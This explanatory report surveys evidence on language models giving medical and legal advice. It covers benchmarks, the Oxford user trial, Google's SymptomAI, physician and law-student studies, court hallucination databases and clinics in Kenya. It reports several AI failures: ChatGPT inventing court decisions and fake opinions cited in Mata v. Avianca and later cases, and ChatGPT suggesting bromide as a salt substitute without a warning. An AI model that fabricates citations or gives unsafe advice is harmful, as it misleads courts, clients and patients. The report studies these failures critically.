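| Tiller and colleagues | 50 questions designed to strain the models | "Highly problematic" answer | Five chatbots, February 2025 | 19.6% |

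The measured error rate depends most on the choice of questions. Even within the Mount Sinai test, ChatGPT Health was wrong in 7% of responses about patients who needed an appointment within weeks and in 65% of those about patients who could stay at home. A researcher could get either figure as the overall error rate by changing the mix of cases. Estimating the error rate in ordinary use would require a representative sample of the questions people ask.

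Written cases can be easier than real life because the writer has already picked out the relevant facts, or harder when the writer has chosen conditions that are easy to misjudge. Real patient questions avoid this selection but often lack the information needed to determine the right advice. The NOHARM study compromises by using cases based on real requests, each written by a doctor, with missing details filled in by the researchers. None of these designs tests how people decide what to type and what to do with the answer, which requires a trial with real users.

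Little evidence compares free and paid models. In CARE-Bench, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, scored 63.4 with the short instruction, while the larger Claude Opus 4.7 scored 58.8 and GPT-5.5 scored 50.3. In the replication of the Mount Sinai test, GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than the slower GPT-5.4 on free-form answers to patient-style questions (74.2% against 81.7%), but about as well when both had to answer with a letter. The differences are small and inconsistent, so paying for a larger model does not seem to guarantee better triage advice.

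Popularity may not be a good guide to accuracy either. OpenAI's store offers thousands of medical chatbots built on ChatGPT by outside developers. *Do No Harm?* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood, 2026) tested 1,500 of them and found that 25% to 30% fell below its threshold for factual accuracy. Among the 1,000 most used, accuracy barely correlated with the number of conversations or reviews. But software scored the answers, and each chatbot got only one exam-style scenario, repeated five times. One scenario is too little to measure any single chatbot's accuracy well, so the test could have missed a real link with popularity.

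## Trials in which people use the models

A model's advice helps only if the person asking supplies the right facts and then acts on the right part of the answer. Researchers can test this by giving some people a model and others a different source of help, then comparing their decisions. The models did not help members of the public in the main trial of this kind. Doctors and law students have mostly done better work with a model than without one, although they also accepted some of its mistakes.

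### The Oxford trial

Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues at the University of Oxford published their trial in Nature Medicine in February 2026. They recruited 1,298 people in the UK and used ten medical scenarios that doctors had written. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* describes one about a young man with a severe headache after a night out and another about a new mother who was constantly breathless and exhausted. Participants had to say what condition the person might have and what to do about it, with options ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance.

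The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group could use whatever they liked, and most typed the symptoms into a search engine, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. In the table, the models' own scores come from The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*. The participants' scores come from heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement* and from the publisher's press release, which appears in Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*.

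| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of the models | at most 34.5% | at most 44.2% |
| People using other resources | 47% | about 43% |

People with a model were no better at choosing what to do than people without one, and they were worse at naming the condition, a gap that heise describes as significant. The press release says only that their results were "no better than the control group", which understates how poorly they did at naming conditions.

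Poor communication was only part of the reason the models failed to improve people's decisions, because the models' advice on what to do was not very good either. When they had the whole scenario, they chose the right action in 56.3% of cases on average. If people had passed on every detail and followed the advice exactly, they would have beaten the control group by only about 13 percentage points.

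### Where the information was lost

Communication explains much more of the drop in naming conditions. According to heise, the models mentioned at least one relevant condition in 95% of cases when given the full scenario, but in 65% to 73% when people used them, a drop of 22 to 30 points. The participants themselves named a relevant condition at most 34.5% of the time, at least 30 points below the rate at which the models had mentioned one to them.

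The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. Participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information. In one conversation, Command R+ missed gallstones because the participant had not said where the pain was. The models also made mistakes. GPT-4o treated one description of symptoms as an emergency and a nearly identical one as a minor headache.

People also struggled to sort good suggestions from bad ones. The Decoder reports that the models suggested 2.2 possible conditions on average and that users kept about 1.33, of which only about a third were correct. Many participants had the right answer on their screen and chose something else, so over-reliance on wrong advice does not fully explain their mistakes. A search engine also returns good and bad suggestions, but people may find it easier to compare a web page's list of symptoms with their own than to question a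 chatbot's conclusion.

Ute Schmid, a professor at the University of Bamberg, told heise that the scores the models achieved "alone" were somewhat misleading, because people with expertise had probably written the queries. This is a fair criticism of the contrast between 95% and 34.5%, which most headlines focused on. It does not affect the comparison with the control group, because both groups started from the same scenarios.

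The participants were also acting from a script. People who are really ill do not have to remember where it hurts, but they may be frightened or in too much pain to type carefully. The Decoder points out that the researchers used the models through the developer interface, without the instructions that companies add to products such as ChatGPT, and did not test reasoning models.

### Newer models

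All three models dated from 2024, so they were old by the time the paper appeared. A newer model could do only slightly better at naming conditions from a complete scenario, but it could give better advice on what to do, ask for missing details, and make its answers easier to use.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that these problems persist. Models tested on CARE-Bench usually failed to ask for missing information, and doctors who used GPT-5.4 in a study by Wu and colleagues often left out its good recommendations. If doctors overlook good advice from a recent model, members of the public probably do too.

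The trial most similar to the Oxford one is Chinese, and its registry entry appears on Syfrah (2025). Researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan planned to include 6,360 participants and finished the trial in July 2025, but they do not appear to have published results. Each participant read one of 48 scenarios and guessed the diagnosis and how urgently the patient needed care. They then used either a search engine or one of two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek before answering again. The researchers can therefore measure whether the models improve on people's first guesses and whether they help more than a search engine does.

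The researchers excluded anyone who finished in under three minutes in the search group or under six minutes in the DeepSeek group, which could bias the comparison. Using a chatbot may well take longer, but the higher limit could also remove more careless participants from the DeepSeek group and make the model look better.

### Google's SymptomAI

The Oxford participants had to decide what to tell the model. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot does better if it interviews people first. The researchers worked at Google, which makes the model they used, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the Fitbit app they recruited through. Between June 2025 and April 2026 they enrolled about 40,000 American Fitbit users, of whom 13,917 completed at least one conversation about their own symptoms.

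The researchers randomly assigned people to five versions of the chatbot:

- An ordinary chat, in which the user decided what to mention.
- An interview with a fixed set of standard medical questions, such as when the symptom began and what makes it worse.
- An interview that covered the same ground but let the model drop irrelevant questions and choose the wording.
- An interview in which the model chose its own questions and updated its list of possible diagnoses after every reply.
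- The same kind of interview, with a list of diagnoses only at the end.

An answer counted as correct if the chatbot's top five diagnoses included the one the participant reported getting from a health professional. The two versions with standard questions were correct 77.5% of the time, and the two in which the model chose its own questions were correct 72.1% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. All four versions did better than the ordinary chat, by an average of 27.6% according to Breda and colleagues. If that figure is a relative difference, the ordinary chat was correct about 59% of the time. If it is in percentage points, the ordinary chat was correct about 47% of the time.

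Follow-up questions clearly helped, and a fixed list of the questions that medical students learn worked at least as well as letting the model decide what to ask. This supports Lin's argument that chatbots need to get better at asking questions, and suggests that developers could achieve much of the improvement with a simple instruction. Breda and colleagues say that all the major consumer chatbots still let the user lead the conversation. Longer interviews may put some people off, though, and if impatient users gave up on them more often, comparing only completed conversations would make the interviews look somewhat better than they are.

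### How SymptomAI compared with doctors

Breda and colleagues also compared SymptomAI with doctors on 517 of the conversations. For each one, two doctors read the transcript and each wrote a list of possible diagnoses. Another doctor then ranked their lists and SymptomAI's without knowing who or what had written them, and put SymptomAI's first in more than half of the cases, compared with the third expected by chance.

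SymptomAI's lists were also more accurate, with an odds ratio of 2.56, meaning that for every 100 cases in which only the doctor's list included the reported diagnosis, there were about 256 in which only SymptomAI's did. SymptomAI and the doctors did about equally well when the doctors were confident in their lists, so SymptomAI's advantage came from conversations that left the doctors unsure.

These results do not show that SymptomAI is better than a doctor's appointment, because the doctors could not ask questions or examine anyone. Breda and colleagues think this made little difference, because SymptomAI also did better on conversations that the doctors rated as complete. But a conversation that looks complete can still lack the answer to a question the doctor would have asked. The panel also had only three family physicians, who may not be typical.

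The reference diagnoses are uncertain too. Only 1,228 participants, about 9%, reported one, and the researchers had to rely on their own reports. Some already had their diagnosis when they began the chat. A person who has lived with an illness for years knows which symptoms matter, and would be easier for the chatbot to diagnose than someone with a new problem. Fitbit users may also be unusual, which the researchers partly addressed by testing the system on 1,509 people from a general survey panel. Software graded those answers, and accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 77.7% for the Fitbit users.

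SymptomAI's results look far better than Oxford's mainly because the two teams measured different things. Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list of five diagnoses, while the Oxford researchers scored what people concluded after reading the model's answers. The closest Oxford figure is how often the model mentioned a relevant condition, which was in 65% to 73% of cases and not far from SymptomAI's accuracy. An interview can therefore reduce how much information is lost before it reaches the model. The Google study did not test whether people would then pick the right diagnosis from the list or get the right care, and it had no group without AI.

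### Whether people notice wrong advice

People can avoid harm from wrong medical advice if they recognise that it is wrong. *But it sounded confident* tested this by showing people accurate and inaccurate chatbot advice about various symptoms, varying its tone and whether it came with a disclaimer. Participants often, but not always, recognised the inaccurate advice, and accuracy affected their trust more than anything else. Tone made little difference, partly because participants tended to find the chatbot confident even when its answer was worded tentatively.

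The disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people wanted a second opinion, so restoring the warnings that developers have dropped might not help much. Trust was slightly higher among people who felt they knew little about health, who are probably also the least able to spot a mistake.

*The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* cites a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which people often trusted medical advice from AI more than advice from clinicians, even when the AI was wrong. This is compatible with the finding that people trust wrong advice less than right advice, because they may still trust wrong advice too much.

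### Legal advice and the public

There seems to be no legal equivalent of the Oxford trial. Researchers have instead asked people how willing they would be to act on legal advice. In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments with 288 people in the UK, using advice on traffic, planning and property law from GPT-4o and from lawyers.

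In the first experiment, 100 people rated on a nine-point scale how willing they were to act on each piece of advice. The researchers told half of them whether the advice came from a lawyer or a model. Those who did not know the source were significantly more willing to act on the model's advice, and a second experiment with 78 people confirmed this. In the third, 110 people tried to tell the lawyers' advice from the model's and did better than chance, so people do not prefer the model's advice simply because the two sound alike.

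Willingness to act on advice does not measure its quality. In one case, a neighbour seemed about to knock down a house without planning permission. The lawyer's advice began with the general rule that demolition requires permission, while the model's began with a section of the same law that it described as covering conservation areas, although the question had not mentioned one. A reader without legal training would have trouble knowing which applied, and could easily prefer the wrong one. The researchers also supplied both the question and the answer, whereas in real life people have to describe their problem to the model.

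Legal experts sometimes prefer a model's answers too. In the study described in Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, law professors graded answers to 40 contract law questions without knowing who had written them. They flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful to students' learning, compared with 12% of the answers by other professors. So members of the public who prefer a model's legal advice are not necessarily making a mistake. But the professors had the expertise to recognise a bad answer, and the questions were the kind that students ask after class, which don't require establishing a client's facts first.

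### The study of 46 physicians

Doctors are better placed than patients to catch a model's mistakes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured how often doctors do so and how the sources a system cites affect them. The researchers built CORA, a retrieval system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, then answers with links to the passages it used. For this study it ran on Llama-4 Scout, a model that hospitals can run on their own computers.

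The 46 physicians came from 21 countries, and 20 of them had at least ten years' experience after their specialist training. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions, for a total of 736 decisions. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their original choice. Nobody told them beforehand that CORA would be wrong on some questions.

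The 46 physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Another 498 answers were right both times, and 105 were wrong both times.

The researchers then looked at the cases in which CORA and the physician disagreed and one of them was right. How the physicians responded depended strongly on whether they thought a cited passage supported CORA:

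| Situation | At least one passage seemed to support CORA | No passage seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: physician switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: physician kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When CORA was wrong, the physicians almost always kept their own correct answer if no passage seemed to support CORA's, but they gave it up in 15 of 23 cases if one seemed to. Chanda and colleagues explain that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the evidence that settles the question, and that the physicians did not reliably notice when that evidence was missing.

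This is over-reliance, but following CORA was reasonable. In the disagreements where a passage seemed supportive and one side was right, CORA was right 121 times and the physician 23 times. Physicians would have scored about 87.5% if they had always followed CORA, compared with the 82.6% they achieved by using their judgement. They would have scored 94% if they had known each time which side to believe.

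The physicians lost more correct answers by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. They stuck to a wrong answer in 61 cases where CORA was right, and gave up a right answer in 17 where CORA was wrong. In the other six cases where they gave up a right answer, CORA had given that same answer, so over-reliance cannot explain the change. Even so, the 17 cases matter out of proportion to their number, because in a clinic they would be patients whose doctor would have been right without the software.

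### How much weight the physician study can bear

The most striking result, 8 of 23 (35%) against 23 of 25 (92%), comes from only 48 decisions. The 95% confidence intervals are 17% to 53% for the first figure and 79% to 100% for the second. The intervals do not overlap, so the difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

It is also unclear whether the passages persuaded the physicians. The researchers did not randomly assign good and bad citations. The physicians judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those already partly persuaded by it may have been more willing to call a passage supportive. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would settle this by attaching different passages to the same wrong answer.

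The study had no group that used a textbook or only looked at the questions again, so some of the improvement could have come from a second look. The results suggest that this effect was small, because all 110 corrections were to questions that CORA had answered correctly. In the 44 cases where both the physician and CORA were wrong at first, no physician found the right answer on the second try. But a textbook might have helped as much as CORA did.

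Newer or larger models make fewer mistakes. In the researchers' benchmark, GPT-5 with retrieval answered 93% of the dermatology questions correctly, so it would have given the physicians about half as many wrong answers as Llama-4 Scout. That would reduce harmful reversals unless physicians also became less careful. They may check an answer less closely after seeing many good ones in a row, and a study of 16 questions per person is too short to show this.

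The questions were also easier for CORA than those in a clinic would be. The researchers used only the 45.5% of the full set for which CORA's search had found enough material. Each question came with the relevant facts and a list of possible answers.

### The trial with law students

The best trial of legal work used law students near the end of their training. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) compared their work without AI to their work with either OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, or Vincent AI, a legal research product that uses retrieval and supplies ready-made prompts.

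The 127 students came from the universities of Minnesota and Michigan. Each completed six assignments, such as writing an email to a client, drafting a contract and analysing a complaint (the document that starts a lawsuit). They did two without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, arranged at random, according to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025).

Vincent AI and o1-preview both improved the quality of the work on four of six assignments, according to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025). Quality improved by about 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent AI. Both tools also saved time on five of the six assignments, by 12% to 28% with o1-preview and 14% to 37% with Vincent AI. Neither improved the quality of a non-disclosure agreement, the only assignment that involved a business transaction.

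LawNext also reports productivity gains of up to 140%, which is more than the other figures imply. Work that is 28% better and takes 28% less time amounts to a gain of about 78%. The researchers may have calculated productivity for each student and then averaged the results, which would give more weight to students who finished very quickly.

The tools mostly improved the work's clarity, organisation and professionalism. o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis in three assignments. The evidence that either tool made the work more accurate was mixed. Accuracy clearly improved in only one case, when students used o1-preview on an assignment to analyse a single document they had been given. A better-written memo is useful, but it can also make a legal mistake harder for a supervisor to notice.

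The students' work contained 11 hallucinations when they used o1-preview and three when they used Vincent AI. With two assignments per student, each tool contributed to about 254 pieces of work, so there was roughly one hallucination in every 23 pieces with o1-preview and one in every 85 with Vincent AI. These counts cover only the work students handed in, which they had a chance to check first. Retrieval seems to have helped, although the numbers are small and the two tools also ran on different models.

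o1-preview is now more than two years old. In April 2026, some of the same researchers released another trial, with about 100 law students. AI improved the students' overall performance by nearly 60%, and the newer tools produced better work than the earlier ones, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*.

The newer trial also tested a different worry about reliance, that people who use AI won't learn the law themselves. Students used it to pull together legal materials, apply the rules and revise their analysis. Those who had AI at the start did better later, even after the researchers took it away, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better*. Schwarcz told Law360 that AI had helped the students understand the legal framework. This is encouraging, but the trial covered only one sequence of tasks and cannot show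 how years of daily AI use affect a lawyer's judgement.

### Why the results differ

The professionals did better with AI partly because they did not have to find the facts. The physicians' questions already contained the relevant symptoms, and the law students worked from prepared assignments. The Oxford participants also had the facts in a script, but they had to decide which ones to pass on and often left out something important. A patient at home has no script. In real work, doctors and lawyers also have to get the facts from patients and clients, a step these trials left out.

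Professionals can also recognise more of a model's errors. The physicians answered 71% of the questions correctly without help, so they often had a sound opinion to compare with CORA's, whereas most members of the public do not. Their expertise protected them only partly, because a passage that seemed relevant often made a specialist abandon a correct answer. Non-specialists may be more easily swayed. In the New Jersey experiment with Watson for Oncology, doctors working outside their field changed their decisions far more often than the breast cancer specialists.

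A trial's result depends as much on what the model is compared with as on who uses it. The Oxford researchers compared chatbots mainly with search engines, while Chanda and colleagues compared CORA with what physicians could remember. If the Oxford participants had guessed first and then used a chatbot, they might have improved on their guesses, which would have made the same models look useful. CORA might have added much less if the physicians had first consulted a textbook.

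The Oxford trial is the relevant one for someone choosing between a chatbot and a search engine. In that trial, people using the 2024 models did worse than those using a search engine, or at best equally well. The Chinese trial, if its results are published, should be more informative for someone who would otherwise guess. Neither trial compares the models with phoning a nurse.

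## Court records, clinics and incident reports

Records from courts and clinics show what happens when lawyers, litigants and health workers use language models on real cases. Participants in studies, by contrast, know they are being observed, and most work on invented cases. When errors occur, courts often describe them in published decisions. Medicine has far fewer public records of this kind, but a group of clinics in Kenya has tested a language model on tens of thousands of visits.

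### Mata v. Avianca and the cases since

In 2023 two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research a client's injury claim against the airline Avianca. Their brief cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes Judge P. Kevin Castel as writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

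Mata v. Avianca was the first such case to become famous, but the database *AI Hallucination Cases* lists earlier ones from Brazil and Western Australia. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025. He includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually a citation. He also includes some cases in which the court never confirmed that anyone had used AI.

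The database had 116 cases from 12 countries in May 2025 (Willison, 2025). By 23 November 2026 it had 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). About two thirds are American. Of the 1,600 cases recorded by June 2026, 1,116 were from the United States, 173 from Canada and 74 from Australia (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026). Charlotin can find American decisions more easily, so these figures do not necessarily mean that American lawyers are more careless.

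Most of the people caught had no lawyer. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American cases in the database in October 2026. People representing themselves accounted for 885 (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). In the UK, the barrister Matthew Lee's separate collection reached 100 confirmed or suspected cases that month. People without a lawyer accounted for 64% and lawyers for 18%, and the rest were mixed or unclear (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). Lee warns that these shares do not show which group makes more errors. But lawyers' errors are harder to excuse, because lawyers are trained to check citations and have a professional duty to do so.

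The records rarely show which product caused the error. Only 117 of the 587 entries involving American lawyers name one. About half of those mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly a third mention a product sold to lawyers. Some people may not have chosen to consult a language model. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior Crown prosecutor in England had cited an imaginary case in the High Court. According to the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), the newspaper understood that the case came from an AI response that appeared during an internet search.

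### What judges did about it in 2026

In January 2026 the defendants in Leiske v. Kidd, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations and false statements of law. The next day the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI to revise the brief without checking the citations, and filed a corrected version. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Addresses AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026) describes how the court considered the possible consequences in July. The court issued a decision on sanctions in November.

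Magesh and colleagues found that legal research tools also misdescribe real cases. In December 2025, a federal judge in Oregon found a coverup in Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, where the lawyers had deleted fake cases but left in the statements of law those cases were supposed to support. The penalties and fees came to $110,204, the largest sum Vaquill found for an American case involving a lawyer.

Opposing lawyers have a good reason to check each other's citations, but this safeguard is weaker when both sides rely on AI. Amir (2026), in *'This case presents the Court with an unusual scenario'*, reports that a judge removed lawyers from a case in June 2026 after finding that both sides had used AI to argue it.

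Several courts have punished lawyers partly for how they responded after someone noticed the error. In June 2026 a federal appeals court fined the lawyers in Lnu v. Blanche $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It wrote that a lighter penalty might have been enough if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they first tried to correct the filing. In LeTennier, a New York appeal, a lawyer whose papers contained 23 fake citations argued that 90% of the citations were accurate. The court still imposed a $5,000 sanction, according to NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*. Courts expect every citation in a brief to be real, even though 90% accuracy would be a good result in many tests of legal tools.

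Other judges have been more lenient. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a bankruptcy case in which the majority of a federal appeals court only reminded a lawyer to take care. A dissenting judge found "an astonishing number" of wrong or invented citations and wanted sanctions.

Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, used Charlotin's data to count American cases and penalties:

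| American cases | 2025 | 2026, to 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 524 | 668 |
| People representing themselves | 308 | 405 |
| Lawyers | 208 | 256 |
| Judges | 4 | 4 |
| Cases with a fine or other payment | 97 (19%) | 58 (9%) |
| Cases referred for professional discipline | 59 (11%) | 21 (3%) |

The share of cases with a fine fell by half, and the share with a disciplinary referral fell even more. Some of the 2026 cases may have been unfinished, as Leiske v. Kidd was in July. Even so, the figures do not show that courts are getting tougher, though Langham sees a crackdown and concludes that judges have run out of patience. Most of the payments were small, typically between $1,000 and $5,000.

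### Why the count is not an error rate

The number of cases in the database is the product of four quantities:

cases = filings prepared with AI × share with invented material × share that a court notices and writes about × share that Charlotin finds

Nobody has measured any of them reliably. American court cases involving language-model errors rose from 37 in 2024 to 524 in 2025. Most of the increase must have come from wider use and closer checking, because language models did not become 14 times worse in a year. The pressure to check has since grown, as judges now also criticise lawyers who did not make the error themselves, according to an ABA Journal article that Currier (2026) quotes.

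The count may now be falling. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. A fall would be more informative than the earlier rise because more people are using AI for legal work. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates (mostly law students) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If use is growing and courts are checking at least as carefully, a falling count suggests fewer invented citations per filing.

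Part of the fall may reflect the time it takes to find cases. Robert's figures imply that 944 of the cases date from before 2026. But Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) put the database's total at 719 in January, so Charlotin seems to have found more than 200 of the older cases since then. He will probably also add more cases from the second half of 2026.

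The evidence that better models explain the fall is also mixed. Researchers at Princeton University gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. GPT-4o invented far fewer citations than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its citations, significantly more than the best earlier models, according to Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* GPT-5.1 came out in late 2025, so newer models may well be better. Lawyers may also have learned to check that a case exists without reading it closely. If so, some of the remaining errors would be misdescriptions of real cases, which courts are less likely to notice.

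Charlotin does not think invented citations are a major problem. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert. The figure of 2,334 is small compared with the number of lawsuits filed each year, but it is a minimum because it leaves out fake citations that nobody checked.

### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year under supervision, see most of the patients. In January 2025 Penda gave half of the clinical officers a tool called AI Consult. Each time a clinical officer finishes part of a patient's record, such as the diagnosis, the tool sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o. A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell means there is advice the clinician may choose to read. A red alert means there is a serious concern.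 The clinician has to acknowledge the alert before continuing, but can still reject the advice.

This design avoids one problem in the Oxford trial, where members of the public had to decide what to tell the model. At Penda the model uses the notes the clinician has to write anyway, but those notes won't include a symptom the clinician never asked about.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits at 15 of the clinics. Penda had assigned the tool to clinicians at random within each clinic. A panel of 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table gives the results for the main period, March and April 2025. The last two columns are approximate, calculated from the reductions Korom and colleagues report.

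| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI | Visits with an error, without AI | Visits with an error, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 32% | 28% | 19% |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 57% | 49% |

Clinicians made fewer errors with AI Consult, but the panel still found a treatment error in about half of their visits. These rates are rough, because doctors rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. The difference between clinicians with and without AI Consult is more reliable, because the same panel rated both groups.

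Some of the improvement probably came from management rather than the model. In the first month, clinicians left many red alerts unresolved, and treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could be chance. The 13% reduction came after Penda had colleagues and managers coach the clinicians who had the tool, and showed each of them how often they left alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The clinicians with AI Consult also spent longer on each visit, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0, and wrote longer notes. The panel saw only the notes, so a visit could score better just because the clinician had written more.

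OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis, selected the doctors on the panel and employed seven of the 18 authors. Nearly all the others worked for Penda. Many studies of Watson for Oncology had similar ties to IBM but weaker designs.

Patients in the AI group did not clearly do better. When Penda phoned patients about a week later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could be due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients answered. Patients' behaviour after a visit may also be a poor guide to its quality. Those given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those given only appropriate ones (7.9% compared with 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicines they wanted.

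### The randomised follow-up

A second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in Nature Medicine in June 2026, tested whether AI Consult improves patients' health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The trial ran from April to July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded it, and three of the paper's authors were Penda staff. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included death and symptoms that had not cleared up.

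Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. It did not mention that the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with AI.

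The adjustment was reasonable because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the other group. But the benefit appeared only after adjustment and could still be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that the tool helped. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the tool did not reduce treatment failure and that any benefit is probably modest.

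The tool again improved the clinicians' notes. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had access to the tool. But the trial found no clear difference in several more specific measures, including whether patients with a fever received antibiotics correctly and whether clinicians diagnosed high blood pressure or child malnutrition.

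Part of the reason may be that clinicians often did not follow the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. The clinicians fully followed 20% of the alerts, partly followed 57% and ignored the rest. The experts considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 72% of cases. The physicians in the dermatology study also often rejected good advice.

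The trial could easily have missed a small benefit. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that a study would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, because treatment rarely fails in primary care. The trial also began in the same group of clinics four days after the earlier study ended. If some clinicians in the new comparison group had already learned from using AI Consult, the difference between the groups would have been smaller.

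Fourteen days is also too short to measure some benefits. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert about his fast heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Without the alert, she would have sent him home. The diagnosis may matter a great deal to the boy even if it didn't affect whether his treatment failed in the first two weeks. But a single case can't show how often alerts lead to such diagnoses or to needless referrals.

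Penda is an unusually good place to test such a tool. It has used electronic records since 2017, and earlier automatic reminders helped raise its clinicians' compliance with guidelines from 40% to more than 90%. Agweyu and colleagues point out that this may have left less room for improvement than in a weaker clinic. But a weaker clinic might not have the staff to adapt the software or persuade clinicians to read the alerts.

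There is less evidence from other working clinics. Agweyu and colleagues cite a small randomised trial in Japan in which notes written with a language model were better than notes doctors wrote alone, and no less accurate. Better notes are useful to a busy clinic, but they are little evidence of how good a model's advice is.

### Harm to patients

Penda's staff can report any concern about a patient's safety, and its quality team reviews each report. During the first study, staff filed seven reports about patients in the AI group and five about patients in the comparison group, and each group's reports included one death. Korom and colleagues found no case in which AI Consult's advice had caused harm. In three cases AI Consult missed an error, such as a prescription for a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy.

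Both deaths might have been preventable. One patient was a baby with a fever and low oxygen. AI Consult had recommended oxygen, but in the first weeks of the study its red alerts did not always appear on the clinician's screen. The other was a young adult with chest pain. The tool was running in the background for comparison and had flagged the need for closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician could not see its advice. Twelve reports are too few to measure rare harms, and staff may not have noticed or reported every problem.

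When people consult a chatbot at home, any resulting harm is discovered mostly by chance. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. He arrived at a hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and doctors diagnosed bromide poisoning. They never saw his conversation with ChatGPT, so they could not tell what he had asked or whether it had warned him. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and gave no specific health warning.

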